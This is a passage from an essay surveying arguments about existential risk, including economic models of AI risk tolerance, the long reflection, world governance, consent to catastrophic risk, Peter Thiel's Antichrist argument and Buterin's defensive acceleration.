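Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model. Small changes in such models can also reverse the advice. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added safety progress during a pause. Its original code missed the best solution, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

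In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner are far more cautious. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an economy run by AI, which grows at 30% a year if the AI shares human goals and immediately kills everyone if it doesn't. With a curvature of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The planner should accept certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. With a curvature of 1, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

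The 0.28% depends heavily on how good Growiec and Prettner assume life already is. They set utility at zero when consumption is at subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. People would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. So the curvature of the utility function doesn't by itself show that humanity should refuse all but the tiniest risks.

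Their argument for spending more on safety holds up better. With a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and with Jones's value of life the figure is still about 80%. In an economy growing at 30% a year, giving up 87.5% sets consumption back by only about seven years.

No such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or company executives would probably make the real decision. These people may be unusually tolerant of existential risk. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. There may therefore be no level of risk that suits humanity as a whole, regardless of who has the right to choose it.

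### Growing rich enough to be safe

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (first version by Aschenbrenner in 2020, joint version in 2025) gives a more hopeful account of how a civilisation might reach maturity. As Growiec and Prettner explain it, the yearly risk of extinction rises as the economy grows but falls as people spend more of their output on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls.

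Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk is 0.1% multiplied by the size of the economy (1 at the start) and by the square of the share of output that people consume. If the economy grows a hundredfold and people consume everything, the risk reaches 10% a year. If they consume a tenth, the risk stays at 0.1% and they still consume ten times the economy's original output. They could then keep consumption constant and spend all further growth on safety. With growth of 2% a year, the total risk over all future years would be about 5%, and with growth of 4% it would be about 2.5%. But if growth stopped at that point, the risk would stay at 0.1% a year and humanity would eventually die out.

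This is a better argument for speed than Tabarrok's urn because it explains why people would become more careful. That care might be very demanding. In the example, people eventually spend more than 99% of their output on safety, and every country that could cause a catastrophe has to take part, even though a country that contributed nothing would still enjoy most of the protection. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. The model shows that a rich civilisation would have good reason to restrain itself, but it doesn't show that rival states would do so without an authority to make them.

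### Risk in exchange for longer lives

Jones found one exception to his cautious results. If AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, people might accept large extinction risks even with a high curvature, because they would be trading a chance of death for a chance of more life. Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this trade, counting only people who already exist.

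He compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching the AI at once therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of immediate extinction below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

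These limits assume that people must launch now or never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. For many settings, he recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most once they have the system to study.

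With his simplest assumptions and a 20% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points, since about 2.5% of existing people would die during that year. A cut of one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about six months. Discounting the future, or valuing each extra year less than the one before, generally makes the best delay longer, but nowhere near millions of years long.

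Bostrom has not withdrawn his 2003 argument. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this out to avoid making the text even longer. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

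Bostrom's model supports accepting grave risk, but it has little bearing on whether humanity should grow up in freedom. A world authority could pick the launch date as well as anyone, and someone would need the power to make every developer observe the pause. The model also implies that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, so any single date would impose some people's preferred gamble on everyone else.

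### How long control must last

Control that lasts a century may only postpone a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point against the claim that reducing existential risk now has astronomical value. If the danger stays high in every later century, humanity will probably not last long whatever people do today.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which comes to 4. Control that halves the risk in the first century alone raises this to 4.5. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after the first, the expected number is 800 without control and 900 with it.

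| Control | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 0.1% after the first century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 centuries | 800 centuries |
| Halves the first century's risk | 4.5 | 900 |
| Removes the first century's risk | 5 | 1,000 |
| Halves every century's risk | 9 | 1,800 |

If extinction risk stays constant, whatever its level, eliminating it for one century adds only one century to humanity's expected lifespan. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't make temporary control more valuable. Its value depends on whether the time of perils is real and whether the low risk afterwards lasts. People who hope that humanity will reach technological adulthood therefore have the strongest reason to protect it until then, provided that the protection ends and doesn't stop humanity from maturing.

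That second condition is severe. If control halves the first century's risk but people learn nothing, and they then face the original 20% risk in the second, their chance of surviving both centuries is 72%, against 80% without control. If they learn under control, but more slowly, the dangerous period lasts longer. In this example, control improves the odds of survival only if people learn at more than about 47% of the speed they would without it. The learning argument therefore counts against control that stops people maturing, but not against control that slows them a little.

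Permanent control looks best in the table because even a tiny risk adds up over hundreds of centuries, but it no longer looks best once the chance of tyranny is included. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that a permanent tyranny is worth a tenth of a free future. Cutting a century's risk from 20% to 10% then justifies accepting up to about a 12% chance that the control becomes a permanent tyranny during that century. Once the risk without control has fallen to 0.1%, halving it justifies accepting a chance of only about 0.06%. An authority that was a reasonable gamble during the time of perils would almost certainly be a bad one afterwards, so it should end when the danger does. But the people deciding when to end it would be estimating a small probability with very little evidence.

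### Would world governance end the danger?

Thorstad complains that people who expect risk to fall have offered little more than vague mechanisms such as growing wisdom. Jebari and Adler (2025) try to supply a better one in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. They define a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, uses an authority people see as legitimate to settle disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. It could range from a voluntary union of states to a single world state with a monopoly on force.

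They think such a system would reduce most extinction risks. Great powers would be less likely to fight with nuclear or biological weapons, and would have less reason to race to build dangerous technology, as the Soviet Union did with its secret germ programme. Governments could share information about a pandemic, and could deflect an asteroid without suspecting that someone meant to use the deflection system as a weapon.

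Thorstad had briefly considered world unity and doubted that it would help enough if the risk is as high as many people fear. The American government already has reason to protect its own citizens, who are 4.2% of humanity, so a government that cared about everyone would have perhaps only 20 times the incentive. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would help mainly by removing the rivalry that makes leaders take risks they would rather avoid, not by making leaders care more. This is a good reply, and the nuclear arms race supports it.

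Part of their conclusion is true by definition, though, because they define the system partly by its success in preventing war. The difficult question is whether institutions that can prevent war will appear. Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, expect nuclear weapons to push states into a common system of control. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, thinks people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee that recognition. He guesses that one will form within about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes almost impossible.

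The evidence for a date is thin. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but nearly all of that rise had happened by 2008. John Mearsheimer, a realist who rejects the prediction, argues that states won't submit to institutions that stronger states use as tools, and that oceans stop any one power from conquering the rest. Jebari and Adler answer that modern weapons cross oceans much more easily than the British navy could, which makes a world empire more feasible.

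They concede that they can't say how far risk would fall, and the benefit depends heavily on this. If risk fell to 2% per century instead of 0.1%, halving the first century's risk would add only 5 centuries to humanity's expected future, raising it from 40 to 45, instead of adding 100. World governance would also mainly reduce the risk from rivalry between states. It would do much less to stop one person with an engineered germ unless it also policed individuals.

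The fall in risk must also last. If the system held the risk at 0.1% for five centuries and then collapsed, returning the risk to 20%, the same early control would add only about one century. Jebari and Adler therefore present stability as an advantage and cite theorists who expect a world system to be stable. They don't discuss whether a tyrannical one might be just as stable.

They treat a world state and a looser union as quite similar, since both would reduce extinction risk. But the two are very different for anyone who also fears permanent tyranny. Daniel Deudney, one of the realists they cite, opposes a centralised world state and wants several separate authorities to have to agree before anyone can use the most destructive weapons. If such an arrangement could last, humanity might not need to create a guardian to get the fall in risk that Thorstad finds unexplained.

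### Putting liberty into the sums

Jones, Growiec and Prettner measure well-being by consumption, so in their models a free person and a closely watched one with the same income are equally well off. None of the models described here includes a chance that temporary control becomes permanent.

Adding even a small value for liberty can change the result. If control halved the 1% yearly risk of Jones's technology but made life worse by a fixed percentage forever, it would still be the better choice with *γ* at 1 unless that loss reached 32%. With *γ* at 2, a loss of about 4% would be enough to make control the worse choice. The more cautious assumption about consumption justifies a much smaller loss of freedom because it implies that people gain little from getting richer, and so gain little from a safer way of doing so.

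Bostrom's timing model can account for liberty because it multiplies each year of life by its quality. But under the model, people should still accept up to a 71% risk of extinction if successful AI would give them 1,400 years under a regime that made each year only a tenth as good as a year today. Those years would be worth 140 at today's quality, compared with the 40 they would otherwise have. Someone who holds the worth argument would say that years of servitude don't add up to a good life, however many there are.

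## Consent, diversity and permanent mistakes (2020–2026)

Any model that puts a value on a free or an unfree future assumes people know what makes a future good. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts they do. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was exceptionally clever and serious about ethics but still defended slavery. MacAskill expects later generations to find mistakes just as bad in today's beliefs. A guardian could make such a mistake permanent, and so could a free civilisation that settled other planets before noticing it.

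### The long reflection

One answer is to postpone irreversible choices. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides the future into three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level and finds ways to keep it there. It then spends a long time working out what kind of future is worth having, a stage called the long reflection. It takes irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy, only after that. Humanity has not yet completed the first stage. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is one in six.

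Ord suggests that the reflection might last for centuries or more. In interviews, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compared this to the few minutes someone might spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours of an 80-year life.

MacAskill wants people to commit to as little as possible in the meantime. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have the AI systems offer arguments and people make the judgements, at least for a very long time. This fits the learning argument, because people would still be practising moral judgement while protected from extinction.

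The proposal is less useful for protecting against terrible futures. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, points out that if careful, modest and compassionate people control the future, they will avoid most of the worst outcomes anyway. Gloor is more worried about events that take control away from such people.

Stocker objects that the stages may be impossible to complete in order. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is a question the long reflection is supposed to examine. This problem is serious if the new government can never be dissolved, but less so if humanity can reach safety through treaties that states can later amend.

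### Who would enforce the pause

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that only a world government could enforce a long reflection. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) attacks the whole proposal, and the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his main argument, that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding those cities would now be ruinously expensive. An authority would have to supervise ordinary life to prevent every change that is irreversible in practice, whereas preventing a nuclear war requires it to stop only a few unusual events.

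Hanson also expects that people living through the pause would get used to a static world of debate, and that many would come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it, and the pause might last forever.

Under the opposite rule, the pause would expire unless nearly everyone agreed to renew it, so a small group could end it early and then do something irreversible. Requiring broad agreement therefore gives a minority great power, and the default determines whether that minority can force humanity to wait or to act.

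A long pause would also be hard to maintain. Stocker points out that the first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the pause would be in its interest, and that everyone would know this. If the chance of somebody breaking the pause were one in 1,000 each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A longer pause therefore needs much stronger enforcement, which makes the case against a 10,000-year pause much stronger than the case against a 50-year one.

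A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defends a looser version, in which people could make very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as society kept trying to find the truth and refused changes that are irreversible even in principle. Ord's description is also fairly relaxed, since he expects people to pursue many other projects and thinks some may have little interest in the reflection. A reply to the commenter objects that, given enough resources, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible. That is a good objection to the wording, but a treaty could list the forbidden acts, such as launching self-copying probes to other stars. Enforcing a short list would require far less power than freezing society, though someone would still have to decide what went on it.

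MacAskill himself now treats the long reflection as only one possibility. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate society that is on track for a nearly ideal future but has not decided what that future is. Such a society would have very little catastrophic risk, keep many futures possible, and let better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn its arrangements. This stability conflicts with keeping options open, because the society would have to lock in the institutions meant to prevent lock-in.

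*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises both proposals as "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but may prove illiberal in practice. It proposes adapting existing markets and democracies, which already correct errors and let people with different values live together, rather than designing a new world order. But markets and democracies work partly because states enforce their rules, and no comparable authority enforces rules between states.

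### Many experiments

There may also be no answer for the long reflection to find. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought real goods can conflict, so no society can have all of them. Athens offered its citizens wide political participation and Sparta offered discipline, and no constitution could have combined the best of both. If Berlin was right, humanity has less reason to wait for agreement and more reason to let societies live differently.

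Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion even if one answer is correct. This applies Mill's case for experiments in living on a much larger scale. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill supports charter cities, which have their own laws, as a possible way to try out different cultures and political systems. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* also quotes his suggestion that people with different ideals could cooperate and trade until everyone had most of what they wanted, without agreeing on a single ideal.

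Suppose any one way of organising society has a 5% chance of being very good. A world with a single system then has a 5% chance of having a very good one. If 20 societies try independent systems, the chance that at least one is very good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and with 50 societies it is about 92%.

This benefit depends on copying. If each of the 20 societies keeps its own system forever, on average only 5% of humanity will live in a very good one, the same as with a single world system. Diversity then makes a complete failure less likely but doesn't improve the average. To improve the average, people must be able to recognise a success and be free to imitate it or move there. A world of sealed societies, each ruled by its own tyrant, would be diverse but have almost none of the benefits.

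The experiments must also be independent. Societies can share a mistake, as nearly all ancient societies did in accepting slavery. If there is a 50% chance that every society shares the same fatal mistake, then even a thousand experiments have at most a 50% chance of including a success.

Finally, a failed experiment must not destroy the others. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of ending civilisation. With 20 experiments, the chance that civilisation survives and at least one succeeds is about 52%. That chance peaks at 59% with about 35 experiments and falls to 36% with 100, because the extra danger outweighs the extra variety. If a narrow authority reduced the danger to 0.1% per experiment, the chance with 100 experiments would be about 90%. So the argument from diversity is a good reason to oppose a guardian that imposes one way of life, but it also supports an authority that only stops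 societies from destroying one another.

### When competition chooses

Societies may also copy what wins instead of what is good. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen", and asks how likely such a future is and what could prevent it. Bostrom raised a similar fear in 2004.

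His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Nobody chose this for humanity, and no one at the time could have organised a worldwide refusal.

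Modern societies seem much freer to choose. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, even though this probably puts them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why such freedom may be temporary. People now have far more wealth than they need to survive, but if growth eventually stops and populations keep rising, they may lose the surplus that lets them ignore competition. Technology also changes too fast for the institutions best suited to it to spread, but they would spread if it stopped changing.

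Assadi identifies three ways to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. States or other groups could coordinate without a government, as fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one place each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them.

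If none of these happens, Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. Anyone who agrees that it would then be unavoidable can calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

With invented values of 60%, 50% and 50%, the minimum is 15%. To get the minimum below 1% with equal confidence at each step, someone would have to be at least 78% sure that each solution would work if the earlier ones had failed. These figures apply only if humanity doesn't go extinct first.

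Technology could help or hinder coordination. Reliable lie detectors or machines that enforce treaties might let rivals trust each other. But Assadi also describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, in which entrants wrote inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could identify an object as a genuine warhead when it contained only a tiny amount of nuclear material.

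An evolutionary future need not be bad. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a fiercely competitive economy of copied human minds. Some commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought this future worse than an endless pause, but Hanson answered that it contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world. Still, success in competition is different from goodness, so it would be surprising if competition reliably produced the best result. If competition permanently destroyed most potential value, that would be an existential catastrophe, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "value erosion".

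This is the best argument against relying on diversity alone. A society that gives everyone plenty of free time might be an excellent experiment and still lose to one that makes everyone work and spends the proceeds on weapons. But the remedy, a world government, could be worse. Assadi repeats Caplan's warning about a world government with no outside rivals, and thinks encouraging states to coordinate may be more promising. A world government would also have to last. If it dissolved into competing states after a million years, competition would shape nearly all the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

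### Mistakes that last

MacAskill and Assadi argue against Bostrom's Maxipok rule in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok would favour the government, because a future that is 5% worse still counts as "okay". But if a free future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

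The calculation counts against any permanent system that makes life even slightly worse, not just a horrifying tyranny. It would apply equally to a permanent ban on a mostly harmless technology. But many people would give up 5% of the future's value to prevent a real chance of extinction within their own lifetimes, especially if they care more about people alive now than about people who may live later.

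MacAskill's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, broadens the argument by asking how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes its claims that this work could matter about as much as preventing extinction, and that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and an average surviving future achieves a tenth of what is possible, the expected value is 0.08. Raising survival to 100% increases it to 0.10, but raising the average achievement to a fifth increases it to 0.16. A guardian that guaranteed survival but halved the achievement would reduce it to 0.05.

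If the target is narrow, today's values are probably wrong in ways that matter, and a guardian that froze them would almost certainly miss it. A free civilisation might miss it too, so the argument supports keeping the ability to change course more than it supports freedom in general.

Forethought considers permanent lock-in during the coming century at least as likely as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first may keep them forever. That would protect peaceful experiments from conquest, but also local tyrants from outside attempts to free their subjects. MacAskill and Assadi recommend postponing such decisions, making major treaties lapse unless their members renew them, and spreading power widely before anything becomes permanent.

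In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how fear of other people's values can become a reason to seize control. Some writers on AI argue that a powerful system whose values were even slightly wrong would produce a worthless future. Carlsmith observes that humans' values also differ, so if every small difference is that dangerous, each person has a reason to fear a future that anyone else controls. He thinks people should take seriously older habits of tolerance, compromise and respect for boundaries, while still defending themselves against real threats. A guardian that tried to prevent all harmful changes in values would never finish, because children always differ from their parents.

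### Despotism or democracy

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö would accept despotism in an emergency. *Who Cares?* (Tännsjö 2021) argues that national governments acted against Covid to protect their own citizens. With global warming, each country gains from its own emissions while the damage falls on everyone, so he expects governments to do too little. Tännsjö has long argued for a global democracy but doesn't believe it can arrive in time. He puts his "utmost hope" in a global despotism that might emerge from an existing international organisation and force the world to leave its coal and oil in the ground.

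He quotes Kant's and Ord's objections to a single world power, but answers that if humanity can survive only by temporarily losing political freedom and prosperity, that is no reason to let it go extinct. He thinks it extremely important that happy, conscious life continues, and he accepts a "total" view, on which a future is better if it contains more happiness overall. On that view, millions of years of good lives far outweigh even a century of enlightened despotism, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

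Tännsjö's example is weaker than his principle. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warns of very severe harm from warming but doesn't forecast human extinction. A despot who wanted to close the coal mines of China, Russia and the United States would have to overcome three nuclear powers, which might endanger humanity more than the emissions. Tännsjö also needs the despotism to be enlightened and temporary, but its subjects would have no way to ensure either.

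Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reject the idea that a small group should decide such things. In *Democratising Risk*, they identify three beliefs behind the dominant approach to existential risk: that technologically enhanced beings could have much better lives than present humans, that the total view, which Tännsjö accepts, is correct, and that effects on the far future can matter more than effects on people alive today. They think few people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which the total view belongs.

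Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of respondents were male. The survey is weak evidence about today's existential risk researchers. The evidence of these researchers' influence is stronger, since a report by the United Nations Secretary-General adopted some of their ideas, a British prime minister cited Ord, and billionaires have funded much of the field. Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that policies meant to prevent catastrophe will do more harm than good. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are best, and they want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking.

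They accept that an unpopular theory may still be true. But a theory that few people believe is a poor basis for ruling everyone else, particularly if it might be wrong. Tännsjö could reply that the public can also be wrong, and that extinction would leave nobody to correct the error. That is a good reason to let a government act quickly in an emergency that both experts and the public can recognise, but a much weaker reason to give power to whoever claims to have found an emergency.

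Democratic control could be strict. If most people understood a dangerous technology and wanted it banned worldwide, the argument in *Democratising Risk* would give researchers no right to overrule them in the name of progress.

### Consent to risk

If a guardian needs humanity's permission to restrict it, a laboratory surely also needs permission before building technology that could kill everyone. If a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and almost none of those people have agreed to the risk. Even if the chance were one in 100,000, the expected number would be 80,000.

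Nobody can require consent to every risk, because drivers, farmers and surgeons endanger people who have never heard of them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system that benefits the person exposed. Driving can meet this standard when the rules are reasonable, since most people both impose the risk and benefit from roads. A project that might kill everyone and would mainly enrich its owners would be much less likely to meet it.

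In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick considered allowing some risky acts if the person responsible compensates anyone who is harmed. Compensation is impossible after extinction, so this argument can't justify an existential risk. Nozick also thought that people may deserve compensation if a ban on a risky activity disadvantages them. The fund that helped poorer countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals is close to this idea, and a similar fund could make a ban on another dangerous technology fairer.

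Bostrom's comparison between launching a superintelligence and risky surgery raises the same problem. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds are. But launching a superintelligence would be a single operation on all 8 billion people, some of whom will die soon without it. Those people could say that they never agreed to a ban either. The usual reply is that putting someone in danger is worse than failing to rescue them. Most people believe this in ordinary cases, but a strict consequentialist such as Tännsjö denies it.

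A worldwide vote would only partly solve the problem of consent. If 60% of humanity accepted a 5% risk of extinction, 3.2 billion people would face it without having agreed to it. People who lose an ordinary vote can reasonably be expected to accept the result partly because they may win the next one. There would be no next vote after extinction, and a permanent guardian might never allow one. Majority consent is therefore a better justification for a ban that voters can repeal than for risking extinction or installing a permanent guardian.

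Those who build a risky technology may also become the guardians. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers whether the first project to build AI with general human abilities could become a world government in practice if progress then became fast enough. Humanity would have consented neither to the risk of building the AI nor to the project's rule afterwards. Someone who opposes guardians because people have not consented to them would therefore have a strong reason to want public control over such a project before it succeeded.

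## Defence without a world authority (2023–2026)

Public control of a dangerous project requires a powerful authority, which the American investor Peter Thiel fears more than the project itself. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments. Since 2023 he has argued that fear of catastrophe could bring a world state to power, and that this state might be worse than the catastrophe. He has said much less about how to deal with the dangers themselves. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a more detailed answer. He proposes developing technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them.

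### Thiel's argument

In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a student debating society, that technological progress had stalled, partly because scientists had become afraid of their own work. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes his remarks on the Singularity Institute, the AI research group that Yudkowsky co-founded and Thiel helped to fund. Thiel said it had once wanted faster progress but had turned into "something Luddite". He then attacked Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. According to a hostile review by the blogger agoat4zazzie, *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, Thiel suggested that a totalitarian world government could be worse than Armageddon, though the review may confuse parts of the talk with an earlier one.

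In the forum discussion *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, one reader complained that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" Bostrom and offered no arguments about the risks of AI. The first complaint is fair, because Thiel treated Bostrom's four possible remedies as a programme, but Bostrom had made no overall recommendation.

In an interview recorded by the Hoover Institution in October 2024, Thiel explained how a world state might arise. He discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. Neither gives a convincing reason why people submit to him. Thiel's answer is that people have known since 1945 that weapons could end the world, so a ruler who talked constantly about Armageddon and promised "peace and safety" could now obtain powers that nobody would have granted in 1750.

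Thiel's political claim doesn't depend on the Antichrist. Technology gives people good reasons to fear extinction, and frightened people may accept a world authority with enough surveillance to stop dangerous research. No one outside it could check that authority, and people couldn't leave. Thiel compares it to an East Germany with no escape, and he thinks that stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring every keystroke. He also expects a society without economic growth to become more autocratic, because people could gain only at one another's expense. In the biblical account, Armageddon comes even after people have accepted the tyrant, and the secular equivalent is that people might give up their freedom and still not become safe.

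Thiel uses the theology partly to change how people see their options. "One world or none", the physicists' slogan of 1946, makes world government sound like the only way to survive. "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both outcomes sound terrible, which encourages people to look for a third. According to Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025), he also told a private audience in San Francisco that he could give many rational reasons against a world state, but only a religious argument could inspire the proper response.

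In 2025 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the argument as *Voyages to the End of the World* in First Things, a religious magazine. They illustrate it with *Watchmen*, a comic in which a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien invasion so that the Americans and Soviets will unite. They contrast this with *One Piece*, a Japanese comic set eight centuries into the rule of a world government that has suppressed older technology. Thiel and Wolfe reject both tyranny and destruction and hope for a "narrow, third way", which they don't describe.

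Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in 2026, after Thiel had lectured in Rome. It is mostly about the theology of Pope Benedict XVI and his rivalry with Hans Küng, a theologian who sought a common ethic for all religions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents the essay as an attack on people who want to regulate technology and the climate. But the essay mentions AI only in a list of dangers and doesn't discuss regulating AI, so the talks and the 2025 essay are better sources for the political claim.

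### How well the argument holds up

There is limited historical evidence that fear leads to a world state. Fear of atomic war was intense in 1946, yet the Baruch Plan failed. During the Covid pandemic, frightened people became more willing to give up their rights, but to their own governments, which closed borders and competed for vaccines. So far, fear has mostly strengthened existing states. The loss of several cities might have a different effect, but nobody has observed this.

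Protective control may be the better gamble even if permanent tyranny is worse than extinction. If permanent tyranny is valued at −0.5 in the starting case of the break-even example, control is better as long as its chance of becoming such a tyranny is below about 10.5%. Thiel's argument therefore depends on how likely a world authority is to become tyrannical, which he does not estimate.

He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry far more about the world state because "no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. The danger is also less neglected than he suggests, since Caplan and Bostrom had both been writing about it for well over a decade.

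Critics also point to Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who would constrain his investments, including people who want Palantir to explain its algorithms. He adds that if regulators are unknowingly serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss the merits of a particular rule in good faith. Thiel's interests don't make his argument wrong, but Palantir is an awkward example for him because a world state would need the kind of tools it sells.

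Reason (2025) quotes Thiel's praise for an older anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". Thiel warns that people can use fear of extinction to excuse tyranny, but this praise relies on the same reasoning, since people could also use fear of a world state to excuse bad acts.

Objections to Thiel's reading of scripture matter less for the political claim, because even a perfect reading of the Bible wouldn't help a secular reader estimate the risk of a world state. In the verse he cites from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, people say "peace and safety" just before they are destroyed, and Paul doesn't call this a tyrant's slogan. Seen & Unseen points out that John used "the spirit of the Antichrist" to mean any spirit that does not acknowledge Jesus. Thiel and Wolfe can reply that early Christian writers linked such passages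 to the prophet Daniel's vision of a final ruler.

The most serious gap in Thiel's argument is that he doesn't explain how humanity would survive the dangers. Haydn Belfield, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, made this objection soon after the Oxford talk, in *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). He accepts that people should speed up protective technology, such as vaccine production, but thinks they also need safer laboratories, tests for high-risk AI systems, and treaties.

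### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin published his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster progress almost without reservation. Buterin agrees that delaying useful technology leads to deaths. But he thinks that AI could end humanity and that people should choose the direction of progress as well as its speed. He calls his programme "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

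The programme develops Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin adds the condition that protection should not depend on a central operator. An air filter, for example, protects the people in a room without giving anyone power over them, whereas a national camera network may stop a bomber but gives its operator power over everyone else.

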